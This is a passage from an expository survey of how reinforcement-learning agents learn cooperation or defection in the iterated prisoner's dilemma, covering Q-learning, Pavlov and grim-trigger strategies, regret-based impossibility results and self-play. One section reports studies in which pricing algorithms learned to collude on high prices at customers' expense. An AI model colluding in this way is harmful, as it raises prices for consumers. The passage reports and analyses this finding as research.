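Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, extended the result to every learning rate α. With a lower rate, one lucky round of mutual cooperation may not raise the estimate for cooperating above *P*, so the agents need several. Let *q*₁ = *S* and let each further round of mutual cooperation move the estimate up by the usual rule, *q*ₗ₊₁ = *q*ₗ + α(*R* − *q*ₗ). Two agents with the same learning rate and temperature end up cooperating if

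2 · Σ (*P* − *q*ₗ) < *R* − *P*,

where the sum includes every *q*ₗ still below *P*. With the payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 3. At α = 0.5, the estimate starts at 0 and one round of cooperation lifts it to 2, so the left-hand side is 2 and the agents cooperate. At α = 0.1 the estimate goes from 0 to 0.4, then 0.76, then past 1. The gaps of 1, 0.6 and 0.24 add up to 1.84, the left-hand side is 3.68, and the agents defect. Under ε-greedy exploration Dolgopolov finds defection at every learning rate.

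The temptation payoff *T* doesn't appear in this condition because an agent in a cooperating pair decides whether to try defecting from its old estimate of defection's value, *P*, before it learns that defecting yields *T*. The threshold for grim trigger, γ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), includes *T* but not *S*. Raising *T* can therefore destroy the cooperative equilibrium without changing what memoryless Q-learners do.

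Dolgopolov also finds that a designer choosing an agent's settings does best with an amount of exploration close to the other agent's and a learning rate of 1, which discards everything but the latest payoff. If either agent learns slowly enough, both defect.

These results describe where a pair spends its time in the very long run. At a temperature of 0.05, the agents in the example would need around 10¹⁷ rounds to leave mutual defection, so any real experiment would end in whichever state it reached first. Even where the pair mostly cooperates, neither agent's policy retaliates against defection. If one agent stopped learning, the other could defect against it forever and earn 5 per round instead of 4.

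### Two learners in step

Agents can also cooperate because their updates happen to match. Suppose two Q-learners remember the last round and play with Foerster's payoffs, γ = 0.96, α = 0.1 and no exploration. Every estimate starts at −25, the value of permanent mutual cooperation.

Suppose both agents start in the situation that follows mutual defection, and both defect. Each receives −2 and lowers its estimate for defecting in that situation to −25.1. The estimate for cooperating is still −25, so both cooperate in the next round. If they then both defect after mutual cooperation, the estimate for defecting there also drops to −25.1, and both cooperate from the next round on. Each payoff of −1 is then exactly consistent with the estimate of −25, so neither their estimates nor their choices change again.

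A single defection by one agent is enough to disrupt this cooperation. The defector receives 0, and its estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation rises to −24.99. The partner receives −3, and its estimate for cooperating in the same state falls to −25.2. The next time both have just cooperated, both will defect. Before the lone defection, the agents had compared only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, because their identical updates had never produced any other outcome.

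High starting values matter here because repeated defection lowers the estimated value of defecting, while the estimate for cooperating, which is still untried, stays high. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) rely on such optimistic starting values in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where they prove that Q-learners sharing a single table learn the Pavlov strategy. *Learned Collusion* (2023) also reports, in its review of earlier work, that Q-learners have been found to cooperate only under some payoff structures and favourable initial conditions.

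### Pricing algorithms and retaliation

Economists study the same question under the name of algorithmic collusion. A firm gains by undercutting its rivals, but all the firms earn more if they all keep prices high than if they all undercut each other. High prices therefore correspond to mutual cooperation, at the customers' expense. Waltman and Kaymak found that simulated firms choosing how much to produce learned to cooperate, though usually not fully.

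The best-known results come from Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021), who simulated Q-learners setting prices in repeated markets. According to *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the algorithms often learned collusive prices. When one deviated, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again.

Retaliation would make prices drop after a deviation, and a memoryless policy cannot produce that drop. But a partner that is still learning may also stop cooperating after a deviation because its estimate of the value of cooperating has fallen, as in the examples above. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to stop the learning and then force one agent to deviate. If the partner still punishes the deviation, the punishment is part of its policy.

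Bertrand and colleagues make the same distinction between retaliation and the theoretical results on memoryless learners, whose cooperation does not depend on any credible threat. A firm that replaced its algorithm with a more exploratory one could profit by undercutting rivals that charge high prices because of outdated estimates, but not rivals whose policies include enough punishment. *Learned Collusion* points out that the simulations exclude this kind of replacement because they assume agents have no discretion over their strategy.

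There is also some evidence from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues (2024) of petrol stations in Germany, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Adopting the tools raised profit margins only when several competitors used them. If the software had just been better at predicting demand, a lone adopter should have gained as well, so the pattern suggests that margins rose because the algorithms affected each other. We can't tell from margins alone whether the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, or which learning rule the software used.

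### Which payoffs allow Pavlov

Working out what strategy an algorithm has learned is easier in the IPD with one round of memory than in a market with many possible prices, because there are fewer possible strategies. Bertrand and colleagues look for policies that are "fixed points", meaning that a Q-learner playing the policy against a copy of itself would have no reason to change its preferred move in any situation. The only symmetric fixed points are always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov.

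Tit-for-tat is missing because it is a poor reply to itself once one player has defected. In Foerster's game, retaliating starts a run of alternating defections, which earns less reward than ignoring the defection and returning to mutual cooperation.

Whether Pavlov qualifies depends on the payoffs. If one of two Pavlov players defects alone, it gets *T*, then both defect for one round and get *P*, and then both cooperate again. Had it cooperated throughout, it would have received *R* in each of those two rounds. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if *T* + γ*P* is less than *R* + γ*R*, which means

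γ > (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *P*).

Bertrand and colleagues state this condition, but a few lines later they repeat it with *T* − *P* as the numerator. That must be a mistake, because the fraction would then exceed 1 in every prisoner's dilemma, which would rule out Pavlov.

In Foerster's game the ratio is exactly 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The table compares this game with others, including three that Kasberger and colleagues use. Those three all give 50 to a lone defector, 25 for mutual defection and 12 to a lone cooperator, but they give 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. The last column applies Waltman and Kaymak's rule for memoryless learners.

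| Payoffs *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Grim trigger needs γ of at least | Pavlov needs γ above | Memoryless Boltzmann learners, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2, −3 (Foerster) | 0.50 | 1.00 | Defect |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Garrido-Merchán) | 0.50 | 1.00 | On the boundary |
| 50, 32, 25, 12 | 0.72 | 2.57 | Defect |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | 0.40 | 0.67 | Defect |
| 50, 48, 25, 12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | Defect |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 (example above) | 0.25 | 0.33 | Cooperate |

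Where Pavlov is unavailable, grim trigger is the only cooperative fixed point left, and it does badly when agents keep exploring. Suppose each agent makes the opposite of its preferred move 5% of the time. Two grim-trigger agents stop cooperating after either one defects, and they resume only when both cooperate by accident in the same round. In the long run, they both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds, compared with about 82% for two Pavlov agents with the same error rate.

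Differences in payoffs therefore explain part of the disagreement between studies. Foerster's game supports cooperation in principle, but its payoffs rule out the only cooperative fixed point that survives exploration. A study that finds cooperation among Q-learners in a game with more generous payoffs differs from Foerster's experiment in both payoffs and learning rule, so the two results do not conflict. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for payoffs that encourage reinforcement learners to cooperate. The algorithm quickly found some that still satisfied the definition of a prisoner's dilemma.

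### What Q-learners with memory learn

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) is the broadest survey of Q-learners with one round of memory. It covers 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with 100 simulated games of a million rounds for each combination. The two agents had separate tables and used ε-greedy exploration. Cooperation emerged in a large part of this range, although the same kind of exploration always leads memoryless learners to defect.

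Schaefer also looked for a formula that predicts where cooperation begins. The formula assumes a population in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect, and it compares how strongly each strategy attracts the population. Cooperation among the Q-learners starts to appear when the ratio of these two attractions reaches a critical value that depends on the discount factor and the exploration rate. Schaefer presents this as an empirical regularity without deriving it, and the formula contains a correction term fitted to the simulations.

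Foerster's game lies just outside the range that Schaefer simulated. If mutual defection pays 0 and a lone defector gets 1, mutual cooperation pays 0.5 in Foerster's game and from 0.525 to 0.975 in Schaefer's. Pavlov can be an equilibrium only if mutual cooperation pays more than 0.5, so Schaefer's survey includes no game that fails this requirement. When extrapolated slightly beyond the simulated range, the formula predicts cooperation in Foerster's game. I calculated the log of the relevant ratio by hand as about 5.6, which exceeds the largest correction Schaefer reports, 4.96. The Pavlov condition may therefore not fully explain the defection that Foerster found, and the learning rule may matter too.

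Much also depends on what Schaefer counts as cooperative. A pair of strategies qualifies if the agents recover from mutual defection and neither gets the lone cooperator's payoff more than half the time. This excludes pairs of grim-trigger players, who never forgive, but it includes three quite different outcomes:

- both agents play Pavlov
- both always cooperate
- both alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection

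Agents learned the Pavlov strategy close to the point where cooperation began. As conditions became more favourable, unconditional cooperation tended to replace it. The agents with the most reason to cooperate therefore often had policies that did not retaliate against defection, so their high rate of cooperation is weak evidence that they had found an equilibrium.

Optimistic starting estimates also increased cooperation, but they were not its only cause. Schaefer set the estimates to the value of permanent cooperation, which encourages agents to try cooperating. When the estimates started at the payoff for mutual defection instead, the agents cooperated less, but cooperation still began at about where the formula predicted.

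Kasberger and colleagues used the learning settings from Calvano's pricing study and compared the algorithms with people. They combined their three rewards for mutual cooperation with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The algorithms never cooperated when both the reward and the discount factor were low. With a reward of 32, Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, and grim trigger is not an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.5.

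Where the algorithms did cooperate, they used tit-for-tat, Pavlov or a policy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two lose-shift agents cooperate every other round. This policy isn't a fixed point. With a reward of 48, two such agents average 36.5 per round, but either could get 37.5 by always defecting. Agents settle on it anyway, which suggests that some apparent partial cooperation comes from incomplete learning.

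When Kasberger and colleagues moved the algorithms between partners in larger groups, the alternating policy disappeared and grim trigger became common. Alternation may have disappeared because an agent that keeps changing partners can't rely on moving in step with any one of them.

### More exploration, or less?

The evidence is mixed on whether more exploration makes Q-learners with memory defect, as it should if they cooperate only because they have explored too little to discover the gains from defecting. That explanation is more plausible for memoryless learners. Sandholm and Crites found that longer exploration helped agents cooperate. In Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, more exploratory algorithms cooperated more than people did when the reward and the discount factor were both very high, but less at low and intermediate values. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated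 Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that Pavlov and high cooperation emerge when agents have strong memory and weigh the future heavily, and that more exploration can either raise or lower cooperation.

Exploration undermines cooperation that depends on outdated estimates by exposing those estimates, and it sometimes breaks up cooperation between agents that do retaliate. But agents also need exploration to learn that defection brings punishment, because it gives them experience of what follows a defection.

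Random variation can also help a pair escape mutual defection. Schaefer describes a noise-free version of Q-learning in which the agents take turns updating, and each gathers unlimited data about the other's fixed strategy before switching to the best reply. Two such agents would never leave mutual defection, because the best reply to a partner that always defects is to always defect. Ordinary Q-learners update after every round, based on that round's outcome alone. If both happen to try cooperating at the same time in several rounds, their estimates of its value can rise together. Barfuss and Meylahn, whose work Kasberger and colleagues cite, studied this role of noise in sustaining cooperation. Noise alone isn't enough, since Foerster's sampled gradients were also noisy and still led to defection.

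## Why no learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner

Independent learners cooperate with some partners and fail with others. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no learning rule can learn to cooperate with every partner who is willing. Their proof uses a game in which neither agent gains by defecting, so the obstacle differs from the temptation that leads naive learners to mutual defection. Alice, the learner, can find out how her partner Bob responds to a course of action only by following it, and she does not know how long he will take to respond.

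### Two kinds of regret

A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned per round and what the best strategy on some list would have earned. Loftin and Oliehoek call these strategies "experts". The simplest expert takes the same action in every round.

External regret compares what the learner earned with what an expert would have earned if the partner had made the same moves. Adaptive regret compares it with what the expert would have earned if the learner had followed it from the start and the partner had reacted. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows both for an agent that plays Foerster's version of the IPD against tit-for-tat, with "always cooperate" and "always defect" as the experts.

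| Agent's behaviour | Long-run payoff per round | External regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defects | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The cooperator has external regret because defecting against tit-for-tat's long record of cooperation would have earned 0 per round. But tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating if its partner had defected. Only adaptive regret accounts for this response, so Loftin and Oliehoek use it to judge whether Alice has done well.

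### One wrong first move

In their opening example, Alice chooses between two actions and Bob among three, with these payoffs to Alice:

| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ | Bob plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays a₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob is one of two possible grim-trigger players. One plays b₁ as long as Alice plays a₁, and switches to b₃ forever if she ever plays a₂. The other plays b₂ as long as she plays a₂, and switches to b₃ forever if she ever plays a₁. Alice could average 2 against either if she knew which she faced.

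She can tell which Bob she faces from his first move, but by then she has already made her own. If it was wrong, she earns 1 per round from then on. She can guarantee the most by tossing a coin and keeping to the result, which gives an expected average payoff of 1.5 against either Bob and an adaptive regret of 0.5. No learning algorithm can do better, however quickly it learns.

### Partners who forgive

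Unlimited punishment for one mistake is an extreme assumption, so Loftin and Oliehoek look for a result that doesn't need it. Earlier algorithms were guaranteed to have no adaptive regret against "flexible" partners. Against a flexible partner, Alice can estimate an expert's long-run payoff by following it for a fixed number of rounds, whatever happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible because it responds only to the last round. In Foerster's game, always cooperating or always defecting against tit-for-tat for *s* rounds gives an average payoff within 2/*s* of the long-run value.

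Many learners are not flexible, and fictitious play is a simple example. A fictitious player counts how often its partner has taken each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose Bob is a fictitious player in the game above and Alice has played a₁ for 1,000 rounds. If she switches to a₂, Bob keeps playing b₁ until a₂ is as common in his count as a₁. She earns 0 for 1,000 rounds and, starting almost immediately afterwards, earns 2 per round from then on. A trial of 500 rounds would have convinced her that a₂ was worthless. If she had begun with a million rounds of a₁, even a trial of a million rounds would have been too short.

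A partner using fictitious play does forgive Alice eventually, and Loftin and Oliehoek define a weaker condition that captures this. Bob is "open-ended" if following an expert forever gives Alice the same long-run average payoff from any point in the game. The early history can delay that payoff by any amount but can't change it. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is fictitious play in any game where both agents want the same outcome and have finitely many actions, but the two grim-trigger players are not.

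### The theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek's main result, Theorem 4.7, says that forgiveness of this kind isn't enough. They use a game in which both agents choose among *N* actions and Alice earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The experts are the *N* constant actions. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her adaptive regret is at least

½ · [(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²,

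where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With *N* = 10 and δ close to zero, this is ½ × 0.8², or 0.32. The best expert in the proof averages 1, so Alice averages at most about 0.68. The bound approaches 0.5 as *N* grows and is only about 0.06 for *N* = 3. The published statement allows any *N*, but the argument needs at least three actions, because (*N* − 2)/*N* is zero for *N* = 2.

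These averages run over an unlimited number of rounds without discounting, so early losses cannot explain the shortfall, which means Alice keeps earning less than she could have.

### How Bob defeats any algorithm

In the proof, Bob knows Alice's algorithm in full. He starts by playing at random, and what he does next depends on whether she ever stops exploring.

If Alice's algorithm explores for a while and then settles on one action, Bob can calculate a round by which she will almost certainly have settled. With ten actions, there is at least one that she settles on with a probability of no more than 1/10. Bob picks such an action. From the calculated round on, he plays it whenever Alice has just played it, and otherwise continues to play at random. Alice has probably settled on something else, so she sees only random play and matches it a tenth of the time. Even counting the chance that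 she settled on Bob's action, she averages at most about 0.2, although that action would have earned her an average of 1.

Other algorithms never stop trying alternatives. Against these, Bob will match any action that Alice keeps to for long enough. After each of her switches, he plays at random for longer than she is likely to wait, and matches her action only if she is still playing it at the end. She has almost always switched by then, so she averages about 0.1, although any of the ten actions would have earned her 1 if she had kept to it. Because Alice will switch infinitely often, Bob halves the allowed chance that she outlasts him at every switch, which keeps the total chance below δ. Longer trials don't help Alice, because Bob knows how long they will be and waits longer too.

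An algorithm can also decide at random whether to settle. Let γ be the probability that it keeps switching when Bob plays at random. With ten actions, the Bob designed for settlers causes a regret of about 0.8 − γ, and the Bob designed for explorers causes at least 0.8γ. Both equal about 0.36 when γ is about 0.44, and any other γ raises the larger regret. Loftin and Oliehoek round this down to get their simpler formula.

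### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem fixes Alice's algorithm and then constructs a Bob to defeat it. No single Bob defeats every algorithm. For example, an Alice who picked an action at the start and never changed it would soon earn 1 per round with the Bob who outwaits explorers. The result therefore describes the worst case over partners. It does not estimate how often a learner would meet such a partner or imply that typical pairs of learners fail.

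The impossibility result does apply to some algorithms proposed for adaptive partners, including the "strategic experts" method of de Farias and Megiddo. These algorithms never stop exploring, so an open-ended Bob can defeat them even though they have guarantees against flexible partners. A computer program could act as Bob in these cases. For algorithms that may or may not settle, Bob's calculation might never finish, so the general theorem has to allow partners that no program could implement. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner.

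A more lenient definition of regret doesn't remove the problem. The paper also includes one that compares Alice with what an expert could earn after the worst possible opening, so that it excuses irreversible early mistakes. By this measure she has no regret in the grim-trigger example, where a single wrong move leaves even the right expert with only 1. The theorem's bound stays the same, because an open-ended Bob never punishes her for the opening.

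The theorem also implies little about the prisoner's dilemma, because the theorem's game has no temptation to defect and the bound vanishes when there are only two actions. But an agent that overcame that temptation might still not know how long to persist with a partner.

### Partners who adapt rationally

Much of what Bob does in the proof would be hard to explain if he shared Alice's goal, because he misses out on payoffs too. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that Bob adapts only in ways that are rational given his beliefs about Alice.

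In one version, Bob uses the simplest of the programs that do best against the strategies he expects. If he is certain that Alice will always play a₁, a rational Bob would not use grim trigger, because it takes a longer program than always playing b₁ and earns no more. If he thinks a₁ and a₂ are equally likely, a strategy that adapts to her is worth the extra complexity. Choosing a learning algorithm then becomes a game in itself.

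Loftin and Oliehoek's other assumption limits how deeply Bob reasons. Level-0 strategies never adapt, level-1 strategies are best responses to level-0 strategies, and higher levels respond to partners who adapt. They do not give an algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption.

Economists had already studied learners who are rational in this sense. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) model players who each start with a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the other's possible strategies. Each player chooses a best response to this belief and updates it by Bayes' rule during the game. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players' predictions become accurate and they end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The beliefs are compatible if each gives the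 other player's actual strategy some positive probability, however small.

This condition is hard to meet because it is circular. Alice's belief must give weight to Bob's strategy, which is a best response to his belief about Alice. His belief must in turn give weight to her strategy, which depends on the belief she started with.

Alice can't avoid this problem by considering every possible strategy. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that for any forecasting rule there is a strategy that does the opposite of what the rule predicts. If the moves are Left and Right, this strategy plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise, so the forecast is always wrong by at least one half.

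A player therefore has to rule some strategies out. Nachbar shows that in many games this creates a conflict if players don't favour a particular equilibrium in advance, for instance if they consider all strategies up to some level of complexity. To exploit what it can learn about those strategies, a player needs a strategy more complex than any of them, so its best response is one the other player has ruled out. Nachbar writes in the published version (1997) that each player "will choose a strategy that his opponent was certain would not be played".

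In one of his examples, two players have no conflict of interest. Each chooses heads or tails, and both earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Each believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. A best response is to guess in the first round and then play the other's first move in every later round.

Suppose Alice plays heads once and then tails forever, while Bob plays tails once and then heads forever. After two rounds, each has seen the other make both moves, so each concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Every reply to a coin-tosser is equally good, so neither has a reason to change, and they lose in every round. Other replies would have been just as rational, so they could have escaped this pattern, but Nachbar's point is that optimising and updating correctly don't guarantee that they will.

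Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. Nachbar requires that players can learn any play within the set they consider, including the play of an "evil twin", an opponent whose moves make the player's own strategy a poor choice. In a coordination game the evil twin also hurts its own payoff, so a player who expects a rational opponent can ignore it. Norman requires only that players can learn the play that optimising players would produce. He proves that suitable beliefs then exist in many coordination games, though not in games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ.

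Norman's result gives some support to Loftin and Oliehoek's proposal, since it rules out self-defeating opponents on similar grounds. But the result still requires both players to have suitable beliefs, so it does not provide an algorithm that works with every rational partner.

Nachbar's conflict does not arise in games with a dominant action, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each believe that the other cooperates with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. Always defecting is the best response to any such partner, and it is also one of the strategies each player thinks the other might use. Both players therefore defect, learn to predict each other correctly and reach a Nash equilibrium without ever cooperating.

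### Partners with no regret

Another way to restrict Bob is to assume he learns well by the usual standard, external regret. A "no-regret" learner's external regret per round shrinks towards zero against any partner. But in the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner must stop cooperating almost entirely, even with tit-for-tat. With Foerster's payoffs, cooperating always earns exactly 1 less than defecting against the same recorded move, so an agent's external regret per round equals the fraction of rounds in which it cooperated. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, note that mutual defection is the only outcome in which neither player has positive regret.

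They study a newcomer who joins a population of such learners in games of a fixed length, where each agent's payoffs are private. They also assume that members do well with each other, meaning that no pair ends up clearly worse off than in every one of the best equilibria of the single-round game. Even this does not guarantee that the newcomer succeeds, because members might use their opening moves as a handshake to tell each other their payoffs. With ten actions and a three-round handshake, a newcomer who guesses has one chance in 1,000 of getting it right. After a failed handshake, members switch to a cautious learning rule and may never reveal what they want.

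Recordings of members playing each other can solve this. Loftin and colleagues propose that the newcomer imitate a member for the opening rounds, then commit to a fixed mix of actions based on the play so far. A no-regret partner will learn a good reply to that mix, so its payoff should stay about as high as during the opening. The newcomer only has to imitate the opening, which greatly reduces the number of recordings it needs. With two actions, the main factor in their bound is about 4,000 if the newcomer imitates five rounds and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ if it imitates a hundred.

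The method assumes that members of the population are no-regret learners and that they do well together, and it needs both assumptions. If they don't do well together, even unlimited recordings may contain no good outcome to imitate. If they aren't no-regret learners, they may punish a single mistake forever, as in the grim-trigger example, so the newcomer has to copy them perfectly.

Loftin and colleagues judge success by the partner's payoff because they expect that, in practical tasks, what is good for the partner will also be good for the newcomer. They compare this payoff with what the partner would get in whichever of the best single-round equilibria is worst for the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma the only single-round equilibrium is mutual defection, so a newcomer who always defects would count as fully successful.

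## Self-play: training against a copy of oneself

In self-play, one policy chooses both players' moves, so every update changes both players. If the policy shifts towards cooperation, the agent's partner shifts too. Two learners of the same type with separate policies don't have this link, so one can start to cooperate while the other still defects. The cooperator then learns from its losses to stop cooperating.

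### What sharing a policy changes

Whether this link leads to cooperation depends on how the update uses it. Suppose an agent without memory cooperates with probability *x* and its partner with probability *y*. With Foerster's payoffs, the agent's expected reward per round is −2 + 2*y* − *x*. An independent learner treats *y* as fixed, so its gradient with respect to *x* is −1 and it learns to defect. In self-play *y* equals *x*, and substituting *x* for *y* gives an expected reward of −2 + *x*, which rises with cooperation.

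Differentiating this combined expression gives a gradient of +1, so the agent learns to cooperate unconditionally. But this means maximising the pair's total payoff, which removes the dilemma. The usual policy-gradient update improves one player's moves and treats the other's as fixed, so the gradient is still −1. Copying the new policy to both players then makes them defect more. This is consistent with the experiment by Piche and colleagues, in which language models trained in self-play became greedy.

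A Q-learner has no gradient of this kind. It records the payoffs it receives, and in self-play those payoffs come from two players whose policies change together. When a shared table starts to favour cooperating after mutual defection, both players cooperate the next time that situation arises, and the table records the payoff for mutual cooperation. With two tables, the first agent to switch would usually cooperate alone and receive the worst payoff. The two Q-learners in step, described earlier, cooperated only because their separate tables happened to be identical, which self-play guarantees by using one table for both players.

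### From defection to Pavlov with one table

Bertrand and colleagues prove that this process can lead from permanent defection to Pavlov. Their learner remembers one round and keeps a table of eight estimates, one for each move after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Both players choose their moves from the same table, each using its own view of the last round, and the learner updates the table using only one player's experience.

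A parameter *g* between 1 and 2 sets the payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2*g*, mutual defection 2, lone defection 2 + *g* and lone cooperation *g*. In the main example, the discount factor is 0.6 and *g* is 1.8, so the payoffs are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by only 0.2 and raises the other's by 1.8, so *c*/*b* is 1/9, compared with 1/2 in Foerster's game. With these payoffs, Pavlov is a fixed point at any discount factor above 0.125.

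The simplest version of the proof has no exploration. The players start by defecting in every situation, and the last round was mutual defection. Permanent defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 9. The lose-shift policy, which alternates between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, is worth 6.5 counted from a round of defection. The theorem places two main conditions on the starting estimates:

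- The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 5 and 6.5.
- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between 6.5 and 9, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

The table shows one case calculated by hand, with a learning rate of 0.1. After mutual defection, the starting estimates are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 8 for defecting and 7.5 for cooperating.

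| Rounds | What both players do | Main estimates that change | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 to just under 6 | Lose-shift |
| 18–23 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 to 7.42 | Pavlov |
| 24 onwards | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 7.5 towards 9 | Pavlov |

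The players first try cooperating after mutual defection when their estimate for defecting falls below their estimate for cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating in that state started below 5, this would never happen, and they would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5, they would alternate between cooperating and defecting forever. The upper limit of 9 keeps them playing Pavlov, because a higher estimate would fall while they cooperated and could drop below the estimate for defecting.

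These starting values have to be optimistic. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, while always defecting is worth 5. A learner with accurate values would never leave mutual defection, which is also a fixed point. To leave it, the learner must overestimate the value of cooperating by more than 0.2.

No player ever defects alone in this process, so the payoffs of 3.8 and 1.8 have no effect on it. The estimates for the two situations that follow a lone defection also stay at their starting values, which favour defecting. The players therefore end up with a policy that retaliates because they kept that part of their starting policy, not because they learned to retaliate.

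For practical use, Bertrand and colleagues suggest taking the starting estimates from a learner whose partner plays at random. In the example, that gives 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. Both values exceed the upper limit of 6.5, yet the same hand calculation still reaches Pavlov after nine rounds. The conditions are therefore sufficient, but not all of them are necessary.

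### Exploration and neural networks

With ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks random moves independently in each seat, so lone defections do occur. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the pair still reaches "Pavlov or lose-shift" with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/α, where α is the learning rate. This does not guarantee full cooperation, because the pair may end in lose-shift, which averages only 2.8 per round in the example, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation (3.6).

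A small learning rate helps because it limits how much each exploratory move can change the learner's estimates. In the example, one round can change an estimate by at most 5α, or 0.5 when α is 0.1. The proof bounds the number of rounds that contain an exploratory move and shows that they are too few to reverse the learner's other preferences, so the pair still reaches cooperation. The proof does not rely on the learner discovering that defection brings punishment.

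In simulations of 2,000 rounds, with 100 runs for each combination of settings, cooperation was more likely when the exploration and learning rates were low. It never appeared when the agents explored 20% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to Pavlov no longer being a fixed point, but by their own formula it remains one in this game until exploration reaches about 25.5%. Exploration may therefore prevent agents from reaching Pavlov even while it is still an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues also varied *g* from 1.75 to 1.9 and found that higher values led to cooperation sooner. Foerster's game corresponds to *g* = 4/3, well below that range.

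Bertrand and colleagues then replaced the table with a small neural network. The network first learned against a random player, which taught it to defect, and then played itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. All five runs they show moved from defection to Pavlov, but by a different route. The network first learned to cooperate after its partner had exploited it, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. It learned to defect after being exploited only at around iteration 6,000. Five runs in one game are a modest test, and the paper reports its settings inconsistently. The main text gives a discount factor of 0.6 and 500 iterations against the random player, while the list of settings gives 0.8 and 600.

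### Do the learners need to share a table?

Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis, because both proofs depend on it. They add that separate learners have been seen to cooperate "most of the time", citing *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023).

Barfuss and Meylahn gave each of two agents its own table with one round of memory. The agents' update rule differs slightly from ordinary Q-learning because it averages over an agent's possible next moves, including exploratory ones, instead of using only the best one. The payoffs were 1.5 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for a lone cooperator, with a discount factor of 0.98. From 1,000 random starting points, the agents almost always ended up cooperating, but this took around a million rounds.

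Random noise did much to lead the agents to Pavlov, as a shared table does in self-play. When Barfuss and Meylahn removed the noise by letting each update average over unlimited data, at most 40–50% of starting points led to Pavlov. When the agents updated after batches of a few thousand rounds, which keeps some of the noise, the share rose above 80% within about 100,000 rounds. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges a pair from always defecting or grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov.

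Q-learners can therefore cooperate without sharing a table. Sharing one may make them cooperate much sooner, but we can't tell from these two studies, because Bertrand and colleagues also used optimistic starting values and more generous payoffs.

### A convention for making up

An agent that cooperates well with its copy may still fail with a stranger who is just as willing to cooperate. For example, Pavlov's way of recovering from an accidental defection fails against tit-for-tat. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the next moves are as follows.

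| | Mistake | Next round | Round after | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Pavlov | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

The last column is the same as the first, so the players repeat this three-round cycle, never both cooperating, until another mistake interrupts it. With *g* = 1.8, each averages about 2.53 per round instead of 3.6. This happens because the players have incompatible conventions (arbitrary rules that work only if both players follow them), not because either is greedy.

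Most of the evidence about such conventions comes from games in which both players receive the same reward, so the failures don't come from a temptation to defect. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a partner one has never practiced with. Researchers often measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

### Levers and card games

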